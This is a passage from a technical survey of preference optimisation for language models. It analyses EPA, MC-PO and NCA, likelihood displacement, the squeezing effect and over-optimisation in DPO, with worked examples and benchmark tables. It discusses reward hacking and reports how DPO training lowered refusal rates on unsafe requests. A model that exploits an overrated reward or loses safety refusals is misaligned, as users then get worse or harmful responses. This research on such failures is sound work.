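−log [exp(r̂(x, y_w)) / (exp(r̂(x, y_w)) + Σ_k exp(r̂(x, y_k)))].

Each response y_k is either a strong negative, which is a rejected response to the same prompt, or a weak negative, which is a response to a different prompt in the same training batch and needs no extra labelling. With one strong negative and no weak negatives, the loss is the same as the DPO loss.

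The gradient, Hong and colleagues show, is a sum of DPO-like contrasts,

−β Σ_k s_k [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_k|x)],

where s_k is the share of y_k in the denominator. They read the weak contrasts as a regulariser that stops training from making mismatched responses likelier. The policy's average over its own responses cancels inside every bracket, just as it does in DPO. The same happens with any loss that depends only on gaps between the implicit rewards of responses to one prompt, because its coefficients on the log-likelihood gradients add up to zero. EPA thus lengthens the list of responses that have a term of their own, but the list still isn't a sample of what the policy writes. A pie recipe is a safe choice of bad answer to a question about tax law. It is also an answer the policy would hardly ever give, so a true negative phase would almost ignore it.

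If C joins the running example as a weak negative, the three implicit rewards start out equal, so each response has a share of one third. The same learning rate then moves the probabilities to 0.381 for A, 0.429 for B and 0.190 for C. EPA now lowers C's probability even though C is the best of the three responses. This would be the right update if C were a recipe.

Hong and colleagues tested EPA on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the UltraFeedback dataset and β = 0.01. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. They also used MT-Bench, a set of single- and multi-turn conversations, on which GPT-4 gave scores out of 10. InfoNCA, in the table, comes from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), and in this comparison it amounts to EPA without the weak negatives.

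| Method | Strong negatives | Weak negatives | Win rate, corrected for length (%) | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 8.16 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
| Weak negatives only | 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.74 | 6.57 |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| EPA | 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 20.55 | 7.29 |
| EPA | 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| EPA | 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 15.78 | 7.57 |
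| InfoNCA | 3 | 0 | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| EPA | 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |
| EPA | 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 23.75 | 7.19 |

Training on weak negatives alone teaches the model almost nothing, as expected when noise is too easy to recognise. Adding them to strong negatives improves results on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison with InfoNCA is the cleanest, because both methods use the same four responses to each prompt and differ only in the weak negatives, which are mismatched responses. Adding two of these to the four raises the length-corrected win rate by nearly five points.

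In theory, the approximation improves as the number of negatives grows, but the results don't follow that pattern. With one strong negative, increasing the number of weak negatives from one to six lowers the length-corrected win rate from above DPO's to below it. Among the settings with three strong negatives, the one with the best win rate has the lowest MT-Bench score. The theorem covers negatives made by perturbing the preferred response in a particular way, and nothing shows that responses to other prompts qualify. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these responses partly by experiment.

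In a more telling control, reported in their appendix, Hong and colleagues gave ordinary DPO the weak negatives as extra pairs, with a mismatched response as the rejected one. With two extra pairs per prompt, DPO reached 18.49 per cent with the length correction and 18.72 per cent without it, against 19.20 and 19.26 for EPA with two weak negatives. Most of EPA's advantage on this benchmark therefore came from the extra responses, and little from the new loss. EPA had a clearer lead with one weak negative per prompt, 21.14 against 18.99. The MT-Bench results suggest that the loss matters more, since the extra pairs lowered DPO's score to 7.42 while EPA with two weak negatives scored 7.71.

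DPO also improved without any new responses when Hong and colleagues required the preferred response to win by a fixed margin. Its length-corrected win rate rose to 22.33 per cent, higher than that of plain EPA trained on the same pairs. So a gain of this size does not prove that unseen responses were the problem. Most of the experiments used a single random seed, and for each method the team reported whichever of three checkpoints scored best on MT-Bench, which is also one of the benchmarks.

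A more direct test of the energy measured how closely the implicit reward followed the ratings of four responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. The average correlation was 0.47 after DPO and 0.58 after EPA with one strong and two weak negatives. These were ordinary responses to the right prompts, so training against mismatched responses seems to have improved the reward more generally, though its correlation with the ratings is still far from perfect.

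The team also varied β and plotted GPT-4's score against the KL divergence from the reference model. EPA and DPO were indistinguishable at low divergence, and EPA generally scored higher at high divergence. During training, DPO's MT-Bench score dropped quickly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked after the second and then fell more slowly. This is consistent with pressure on more responses delaying over-optimisation. But every extra negative also changes the size of the updates and how quickly the loss on a pair fades, and either change could delay the decline. EPA scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 42 per cent against 46 per cent, and it needs more memory and computation.

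### Choosing the rejected response with the policy

Chen and colleagues leave DPO's loss as it is and change which rejected response goes into it. They define an energy-based model

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)) / Z_θ(x),

where μ is the distribution that the candidate responses come from. Its maximum-likelihood gradient has a negative phase, the average of ∇r̂ over p_θ, which they estimate with a single step of contrastive divergence. The step takes a handful of candidates, weights each by exp(r̂) and draws one at random in proportion to the weights. Candidates with implicit rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Their method, MC-PO (MC for Monte Carlo), uses the drawn response as the rejected one and repeats the draw as the policy changes.

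Unlike DPO, MC-PO makes the rejected response depend on the current model, as contrastive divergence does. The candidates remain fixed, however, and their weights are set by the implicit reward, not the policy's probability, so p_θ equals the policy only if μ is the reference model and β is 1. In the main experiments, μ was a mixture of other language models.

Chen and colleagues prove that their estimate of the negative phase is unbiased in two cases, but neither describes training on preferences. In the first, the preferred response is itself a draw from p_θ. The positive and negative phases then cancel on average, so the expected update is zero. In the second, μ equals p_θ. By their definition of p_θ, this requires the implicit reward to be the same for every response that μ can produce, which is true only before training begins. The proofs motivate the method but don't show that it follows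 the maximum-likelihood gradient.

The main experiments used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The best-ranked response was the preferred one, and the baselines drew the rejected one at random from the rest. Another language model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Starting from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MC-PO had win rates of 35.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.7 and 60.3 per cent for DPO. With a Mistral model the gaps were 5.8 and 10.7 points, but DPO's results varied widely over three seeds, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points.

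A test with several rejected responses per prompt separates the effect of the number of negatives from the effect of how they are chosen. Raising the number of randomly chosen negatives from one to three took the Llama model from 33.7 to 34.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a difference well within the noise. When the negatives were chosen by implicit reward, the same increase raised the score from 35.8 to 37.4. Ordinary DPO scored only 34.2 when the preferred response was paired with every candidate in turn, which took four times as long to train. If DPO suffered mainly from having too few negatives, the random ones should have helped more. The negatives that helped were those with a high implicit reward, where the current energy is most likely to be too low.

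A simpler explanation, though, is that responses with a high implicit reward tend to be good, and learning to tell good responses from slightly better ones may be more useful than learning to tell good from bad. Chen and colleagues found that always taking the candidate with the lowest weight gave poor and erratic results, and that results declined as they removed the higher-ranked candidates from the pool. Both findings fit either explanation. All the candidates were recorded, ranked answers to the right prompt, so the experiments don't show what happens to the energy of responses outside the data.

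A rejected response can closely resemble the preferred one and still make a poor negative. Another test added a copy of the preferred response, with two tokens swapped, to the candidates. When DPO used that copy as the rejected response, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1 per cent. When the copy was just one of the candidates, DPO with random choice reached 23.6 per cent and MC-PO reached 29.0 per cent.

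Using responses the policy has just written would come closest to a real negative phase. In the preprint of the same paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) regenerated the candidates twice during training, starting from an instruction-tuned Llama model. This raised MC-PO from 66.9 to 72.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.7 to 77.7 on Arena-Hard. DPO with fresh responses and a random choice among the rejected ones reached only 73.3 on Arena-Hard but did equally well on AlpacaEval 2, so the benefit there came from the fresh responses and not from the choice among them. Fresh sampling also replaces the preferred responses, however, so the gain may come from better examples to imitate. According to the preprint, the selection step makes training take about 30 per cent longer than DPO.

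### A loss in which the average survives

InfoNCA, EPA and MC-PO all depend only on gaps between implicit rewards, so the policy's average cancels in each of them. NCA, the other method in the 2024 paper that introduced InfoNCA, is different. It follows the binary version of noise-contrastive estimation, which classifies each response separately as data or noise. For a pair, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(y_l)).

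Here the preferred response counts as data, and the noise is an even mixture of the two recorded responses. Binary noise-contrastive estimation normally has to learn the partition function as an extra parameter, but with the implicit reward the partition function is already 1.

Under NCA, the coefficients on the two log-likelihood gradients no longer have to match. Suppose both responses have become less likely during training, so that the implicit rewards are −1 for y_w and −3 for y_l. NCA then raises log π_θ(y_w|x) with a coefficient of 0.60β and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) with a coefficient of 0.02β. The difference, 0.57β, multiplies the average over the policy's own responses. This term acts as a negative phase, raising the energy of those responses. The difference can also be negative, as it is when the implicit rewards are 1 for y_w and 0 for y_l. The term then lowers the energy of the policy's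 responses, which restrains further movement away from the reference model.

In the running example, with β at 1 and comparisons of A and B only, NCA has a single optimum. If B wins two times out of three, the implicit rewards are −0.405 for A and 0.288 for B. The gap between them is 0.693, the same as under the Bradley-Terry model, but NCA also fixes their levels. A, B and C each have a probability of one third. C's value is no longer arbitrary, but it still contains no information about C. The best policy for the true rewards gives C a probability of one half.

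If the missing negative phase were DPO's main weakness, NCA should do better, but it did worse in these tests. Hong and colleagues measured a length-corrected win rate of 14.6 per cent for NCA and 17.4 per cent for DPO on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues found that NCA scored below DPO on both benchmarks with all three starting models. With the fine-tuned Llama model, for example, NCA scored 20.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 33.7 per cent. But NCA's fixed levels hold the policy closer to the reference model, and neither comparison matched the methods by KL divergence. The lower scores could therefore mean that the extra term doesn't help, or that NCA's policies had moved less by the end of training.

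## Where probability goes during training

Many policies that favour unseen responses have the same DPO loss. Whether training ends at one of them depends on how the network's parameters link the unseen responses to the recorded ones. Probability often seems to leave the recorded pair, because the preferred response commonly becomes less likely during training, along with the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must gain what the pair loses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

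### One pair with separate logits

A single pair can't cause displacement if every response has its own logit. A training step raises the preferred response's logit by an amount a and lowers the rejected response's by the same amount. The preferred response's weight grows by a factor of exp(a). The total weight can't grow by as large a factor, because no other response gains weight, so the preferred response's probability always rises. In the running example, one step raised B's probability from 0.25 to 0.391.

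The same is true of responses with many tokens if every possible prefix has its own next-token logits. Where the two responses first differ, the preferred token's logit rises and the rejected token's falls. After that point in the text, each training step raises the probability of every remaining token in the preferred response.

Displacement therefore requires either several interacting pairs or shared parameters. Several pairs are enough when the response preferred in one pair loses to a third response in another. In the changed example from the second section, most people prefer B to A, but the best policy correctly lowers B's probability because C is better than both.

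*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates displacement with three responses whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training on one comparison, in which the second response is preferred to the first, lowers the probability of both and raises that of the third. This can't happen if each response has its own logit, in which case the step used in the running example would give 0.26, 0.44 and 0.30. The paper attributes the displacement to the absence of the partition function from DPO's loss. This explains why the loss doesn't counteract a shift towards the third response, but something else has to start the shift.

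### How shared parameters move an unseen response

Suppose A, B and C now share one parameter, θ, which starts at zero. Each response has a fixed number called its feature, and its logit changes by θ times that feature. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives DPO's update for models of this kind: each step moves the parameters in the direction of the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. If A has a feature of 2 and B has a feature of 1, training on a preference for B over A lowers θ, which raises the logit of any response with a negative feature. In the table, C has a feature of −2, the learning rate is still 0.811, and β is 1.

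| Response | Feature | Reference probability | Logit change after one step | Probability after one step | Probability at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | −0.811 | 0.234 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | −0.405 | 0.175 | 0.1 |
| C | −2 | 0.25 | +0.811 | 0.591 | 0.8 |

After one step, B goes from half as likely as A to 0.75 times as likely, and the loss on the verdict falls from 0.693 to 0.511. But B's probability falls, and the probability of C, which no annotator compared with anything, more than doubles. The last column shows where training stops if B wins two comparisons out of three. With separate logits, the same data left C's probability at 0.261.

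The displacement happens to help in the running example because C is the best response. If A were "Never", B "No" and C "Yes", the same shift in probability would turn a refusal into an agreement.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) traces the effect in networks with many parameters to the inner product between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to the squared length of its own gradient minus that inner product, so it falls if the inner product is larger. At the start of the example, the gradients are 0.25 for B and 1.25 for A, so B's log-probability changes in proportion to 0.0625 − 0.3125, which is negative.

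### A tree with 27 sequences

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of shift in the same 2024 paper as the proposition about DPO's many minima, using a problem small enough to track every response. The policy, a small recurrent network that uses the same parameters at every step, chooses one of three actions three times in a row, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then trained it on one comparison between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO or a related method called SLiC, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

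All three methods moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, mostly to a few of them, and the preferred sequence could lose much of its probability. The results were noisy. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept a substantial probability, and three repeats with the same β gave different outcomes.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss having many minima. That explains the variation between runs, but a policy with separate logits for every state would have made the preferred sequence more likely at each step. The network's shared parameters must therefore have caused the falls in its probability. A single comparison is also a deliberately extreme case, so the experiment shows that the shift can happen, but not how large it is in a language model.

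### Single-token answers

Earlier explanations attributed displacement in language models to limited model capacity, the number of training pairs, the length of the responses or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors at once. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, they ran DPO in ten separate runs, each on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

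| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
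| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

The largest fall in probability, with Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. In the harmful cases, the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with base models without the fine-tuning.

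Their explanation extends the feature example from single numbers to vectors. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the rejected token's. Two things then push the preferred token's probability down: an unembedding that points the same way as the rejected token's, and other likely tokens whose unembeddings point along the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one. For example, if "No" is preferred to "Never", subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards the unembedding of "Yes".

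The theorems assume very small training steps and treat each hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas in a real network the embeddings of different texts depend on the same weights. The experiments are also deliberately narrow, using a single prompt where practical training uses many. They do show that displacement can occur without long responses or conflicting data.

### Similar responses and lost refusals

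The two responses in a longer pair can resemble each other in several ways. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues argued in *Smaug* (2024) that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, in which few tokens differ.

DPO can make a correct token less likely. Suppose the rejected response differs from the preferred one by a single wrong token, and the next token is the same in both. DPO raises that next token's logit after the correct text and lowers it after the wrong text. If its probability is 0.9 after the correct text and 0.6 after the wrong text, the upward push is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the downward push to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the two texts are so alike that any change affects both equally, the net push is proportional to −0.3, and the token becomes less likely even after the correct text.

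Razin and colleagues tested edit distance against their own measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Higher scores should mean more displacement. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. If the preferred sum is (3, 0), a rejected sum of (4, 1) gives a score of 12 − 9 = 3, and a rejected sum of (1, 3) gives 3 − 9 = −6.

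For each measure, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each set separately. The order of the sets by CHES score exactly matched their order by displacement. The preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring set and gained probability in the lowest. Sets chosen by edit distance showed no such pattern, and in nearly all of them the preferred responses became more likely.

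This is strong evidence for the CHES score on ordinary data. It is weaker evidence for pairs made by small edits, because two answers to an UltraFeedback prompt are seldom near copies. The test with two swapped tokens in the previous section showed that such pairs can do damage. The CHES score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive. Part of the score's success may therefore come from length.

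Displacement matters most when probability moves from safe responses to harmful ones. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred to other responses, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

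On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. Training had no competing goal of helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Pairs in which both responses were refusals, or both were harmful, tended to have the highest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. Training with DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. The smaller dataset could have limited the harm but wouldn't explain the increase, so the displacement came largely from the choice of pairs.

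### Lowering an unlikely response

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way for a preferred response to lose probability, called the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, which turns a language model's logits into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability reduces its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

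In the next table, four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01. A step of size 1 lowers the probability of either the least likely token, N, or the most likely one, K.

| Token | Before | After lowering N | After lowering K |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| M | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| N | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

N's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet K's rose by about 0.10, with nearly all of the increase coming from L and M. If L were the start of a good answer, training against N would have made that answer less likely. Lowering K instead raises the probability of every other token. Ren and Sutherland prove that the lowered token always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. The rest tend to lose probability, and this tendency is strongest when one token already has most of it.

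A preference dataset often contains responses that another model wrote, so the rejected response may already be very unlikely under the policy. To see what DPO does in this case, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the training data, such as paraphrases and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell after at most a brief rise, and the probability of the other tracked responses fell too. Paraphrases of preferred responses lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones, so the comparisons did affect unseen text in the intended direction, but this effect was smaller than the general decline.

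The most likely next tokens gained probability. At each position of the preferred response, the team took the token to which the model gave the highest probability, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The average total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't form a response that the model would write, because each one is predicted from the preferred response's text and not from the tokens chosen before it. The rise therefore shows that the next-token distributions became more peaked, but not which complete responses became more probable.

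Two further results support the explanation. The probabilities fell faster when the model had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes its distributions more peaked. They fell more slowly when Ren and Sutherland first trained the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, which made the rejected responses less unlikely.

However, the squeezing effect occurs only where the two responses have diverged. The increases in proportion to probability come from the policy's average, which cancels wherever both responses have the same text so far. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work. In Razin and colleagues' single-token tests, both tokens follow the same prompt, so the squeezing effect can't explain those falls. It also doesn't explain the lost refusals well, because the models had written the rejected responses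 themselves. Displacement is the fall itself and squeezing is one of its causes, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing.

That paper traces squeezing to the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses, which make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives, which are rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. DPO gives these pairs a small weight, but that weight scales the upward and downward pushes equally. If the preferred token has a probability of 0.95 and the rejected one 0.01, the pushes on their logits are in proportion to 0.05 and 0.99, so the downward push is much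 larger, however small the weight. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that trains on newly generated responses, and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

### When a fall is expected

In *From r to Q**, Rafailov and colleagues reply that preferred responses should become less likely under the usual training procedure. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses:

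E[β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), for y drawn from π_ref.

Averaged over the reference model's responses, the implicit reward is a negative multiple of the forward KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the policy's responses instead. The forward divergence is zero at the start of training and positive once the two models differ, so the average implicit reward has to fall. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If those responses then look like samples from the reference model, their average implicit reward has to fall as well.

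In the running example, that fine-tuning can change the sign of the average implicit reward on the preferred responses. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, A, B and C make up 17.8, 33.3 and 48.9 per cent of the preferred responses. With the original reference model, which gives A a probability of 0.5, the best policy has an average implicit reward of +0.216 on these responses. With the same preferences but a reference model that matches these percentages exactly, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.063, 0.238 and 0.698, and the average falls to −0.121.

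Rafailov and colleagues' measurements fit this. When they fine-tuned a Pythia model on preferred summaries before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell. Without that step, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred summaries' rewards stayed above zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) concludes from the argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses, but the argument applies only when those responses resemble the reference model's own.

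Even then, the argument explains only the direction in which the average moves. The identity holds for any policy that has moved, even towards terrible answers, so it can't predict where the probability goes. It also doesn't predict a large fall. When Llama-3-8B gave "Sure" a probability of 0.98, DPO could have widened the gap by making "Yes" even less likely, while barely lowering the probability of "Sure". Instead, "Sure" fell to 0.39 and tokens such as "No" gained. The forward KL divergence was large because the model had moved a long way, but the embeddings explain why it moved in that direction. The argument also doesn't cover the displacement in models without prior fine-tuning.

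Rafailov and colleagues later compared the fall in the likelihood of preferred summaries with the quality of the output. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with a range of β values, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. They plotted the win rate against the square root of the forward KL divergence, which they estimated from the average log-ratio of preferred summaries in held-out data. As the preferred summaries became less likely, the win rate rose at first and then dipped. Some fall therefore accompanies improvement, and the forward-KL account is enough to explain why it isn't alarming. That account doesn't explain the dip, because the same identity holds on both sides of the peak.

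Quality can improve while preferred responses become less likely, partly because most of the fall may come from very few tokens. Im and colleagues measured the change in each token's log-probability after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A change of −10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token remains likely. The probability of a complete response can therefore exaggerate how much the model's behaviour has changed, or hide a serious change if the affected token determines whether the model refuses or complies.

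## Over-optimisation when there is no separate reward model

Someone has to judge a policy's responses to tell whether they have got worse, because their probabilities alone don't show it. Gao and colleagues could see over-optimisation as a gap between the proxy's score and the gold model's. If the implicit reward replaces the proxy, its curve is known before training starts. Its average over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so plotting it against that divergence gives a straight line with slope β, whether the responses are good or bad.

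The full objective from reinforcement learning, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, doesn't help either. In reinforcement learning, it rises during training as the policy is optimised against a fixed reward model. If the implicit reward replaces the reward model's score, the objective is zero at every step, because the policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward.

The implicit reward can still rise while the true reward falls, so tracking the implicit reward alone would not reveal the decline. In the running example, one of the policies that fit the comparisons of A and B perfectly gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and C 0.10. With β at 1, its average implicit reward is 0.125, up from zero for the reference model, but its average true reward is 0.451, down from 0.520. People would prefer its response to the reference model's only 48.5 per cent of the time.

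In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation appears in DPO, and asked whether a slight drop in performance in one of their experiments was an example of it.

### A definition for DPO

The 2024 scaling study by Rafailov and colleagues, which also contains the argument about DPO's many minima, defines over-optimisation without the proxy's curve. In place of the gold score, it uses the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative. On this definition, DPO over-optimises when the win rate falls while the KL divergence from the reference model grows.

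Such a fall in win rate is evidence that the implicit reward is wrong, because a correct reward would not produce one. Lowering β in the formula for the best policy raises the odds of every better response against every worse one. If the judge's choices follow the same reward, the win rate against a fixed alternative can therefore only go up. The table compares the best policies for the true rewards in the running example with the reference model.

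| β | KL divergence | Win rate against the reference model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 63.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 69.2 |

If DPO recovered the judge's reward at every β, win rate would rise with KL divergence and then level off. If it instead rises and then falls, at least one of the conditions for recovering the reward has failed, but this doesn't show which one.

Errors in the reward also distort the policy more when β is small. If the implicit reward of a response is too high by 0.5, the policy produces it about 1.6 times too often at β = 1 and about 148 times too often at β = 0.1, relative to a response with the right reward.

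In reinforcement learning, reward hacking involves a separate reward model that scores the policy's responses throughout training. When the policy happens to write a response that the reward model overrates, the update makes similar responses more likely, and the policy then writes more of them. An overrated response does no harm as long as the policy never writes it. DPO training doesn't search for overrated responses in this way, because it never samples from the policy. But DPO computes the reward from the policy's probability of writing a response, so when a response is overrated, the policy already produces it too often.

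Over-optimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pairs and its loss on held-out pairs rises. In their study of preference rankings, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one pass through Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses at various points. The win rate rose and then fell, and the loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop. The 500 prompts came from the training data, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the decline. Chen and colleagues measured the model's distance from its starting point by the change in its weights, not by KL divergence, so the result fits the definition of over-optimisation only loosely.

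### The 2024 scaling study

The summarisation experiment described earlier covered every combination of three losses, three sizes of Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven values of β, for a total of 63 training runs. After fine-tuning, each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs of summaries. To measure win rates, Rafailov and colleagues had each model summarise 256 held-out posts, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare each summary with the human-written one, with the two shown in random order.

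The losses differ in how they treat the gap between the implicit rewards of the two summaries. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO's is (gap − 1)² here, with a target of 1 instead of Azar and colleagues' 1/2. SLiC's is max(0, 1 − gap), which is zero once the gap reaches 1 and, unlike IPO's, doesn't penalise a wider gap. The same β therefore lets the policy move different amounts from the reference model under different losses, so a fair comparison has to consider the KL divergence that each run reached.

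Under all three losses, win rates rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then declined. The same happened within single runs. With wide KL budgets (small values of β), the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse, while the KL divergence kept growing.

A quarter of the data is 23,000 pairs, or about 180 updates of 128 pairs each. The learning rate was still increasing for the first 150 of those updates, so the decline began soon after it reached its maximum. No model had seen any pair twice by then, so memorisation probably explains little of the decline. However, the team evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may be somewhat before or after the quarter mark. Win rates from 256 posts also have a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50 per cent, so a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints means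 little. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is that the pattern recurs across losses and model sizes.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models. Its win rate started to decline almost immediately and never came close to theirs. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation.

This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results. They found that policy size made almost no difference to where the gold score peaked, but that larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In DPO the same network serves as both policy and proxy, so making it larger improves the proxy too.

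IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than the other losses did at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses widens. But SLiC's loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and SLiC still over-optimised about as much as DPO, which complicates that explanation. It may matter more that IPO's loss rises again if the gap exceeds a target, although the study didn't test this separately.

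An appendix to the study suggests that small values of β might do worse because the token-level value V gives more weight to the highest-reward continuations as β gets smaller. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5, and the rewards that follow them are 1 and 0. The value is then 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. If the data never contained the first token and its reward of 1 is a mistake, a small β carries nearly all of that error into the value of the preceding text.

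Reinforcement learning from fixed datasets has a known failure of this kind, in which training fits each value to an estimate of the next one and errors spread backwards. DPO doesn't fit values this way. The values cancel when the token terms of a response are added up, and the equation that connects them holds for every language model. So the appendix shows where errors could occur, but not that DPO's training causes them.

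### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues had summarised their reinforcement learning curves with a formula, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same one to the win rates:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to DPO's coefficient. The first term, αd, is the gain from moving away from the reference model, and the second is a loss that eventually outgrows it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is twice β, for example, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. The formula gives zero at d = 0, which suits a gold score measured from its starting value. The reference model already wins some comparisons, so for win rates the formula has to describe the gain over its starting win rate.

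The law fitted DPO, IPO and SLiC well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the law. The data therefore support a steep early gain followed by a decline, but give no reason to prefer the logarithm to a simpler curve.

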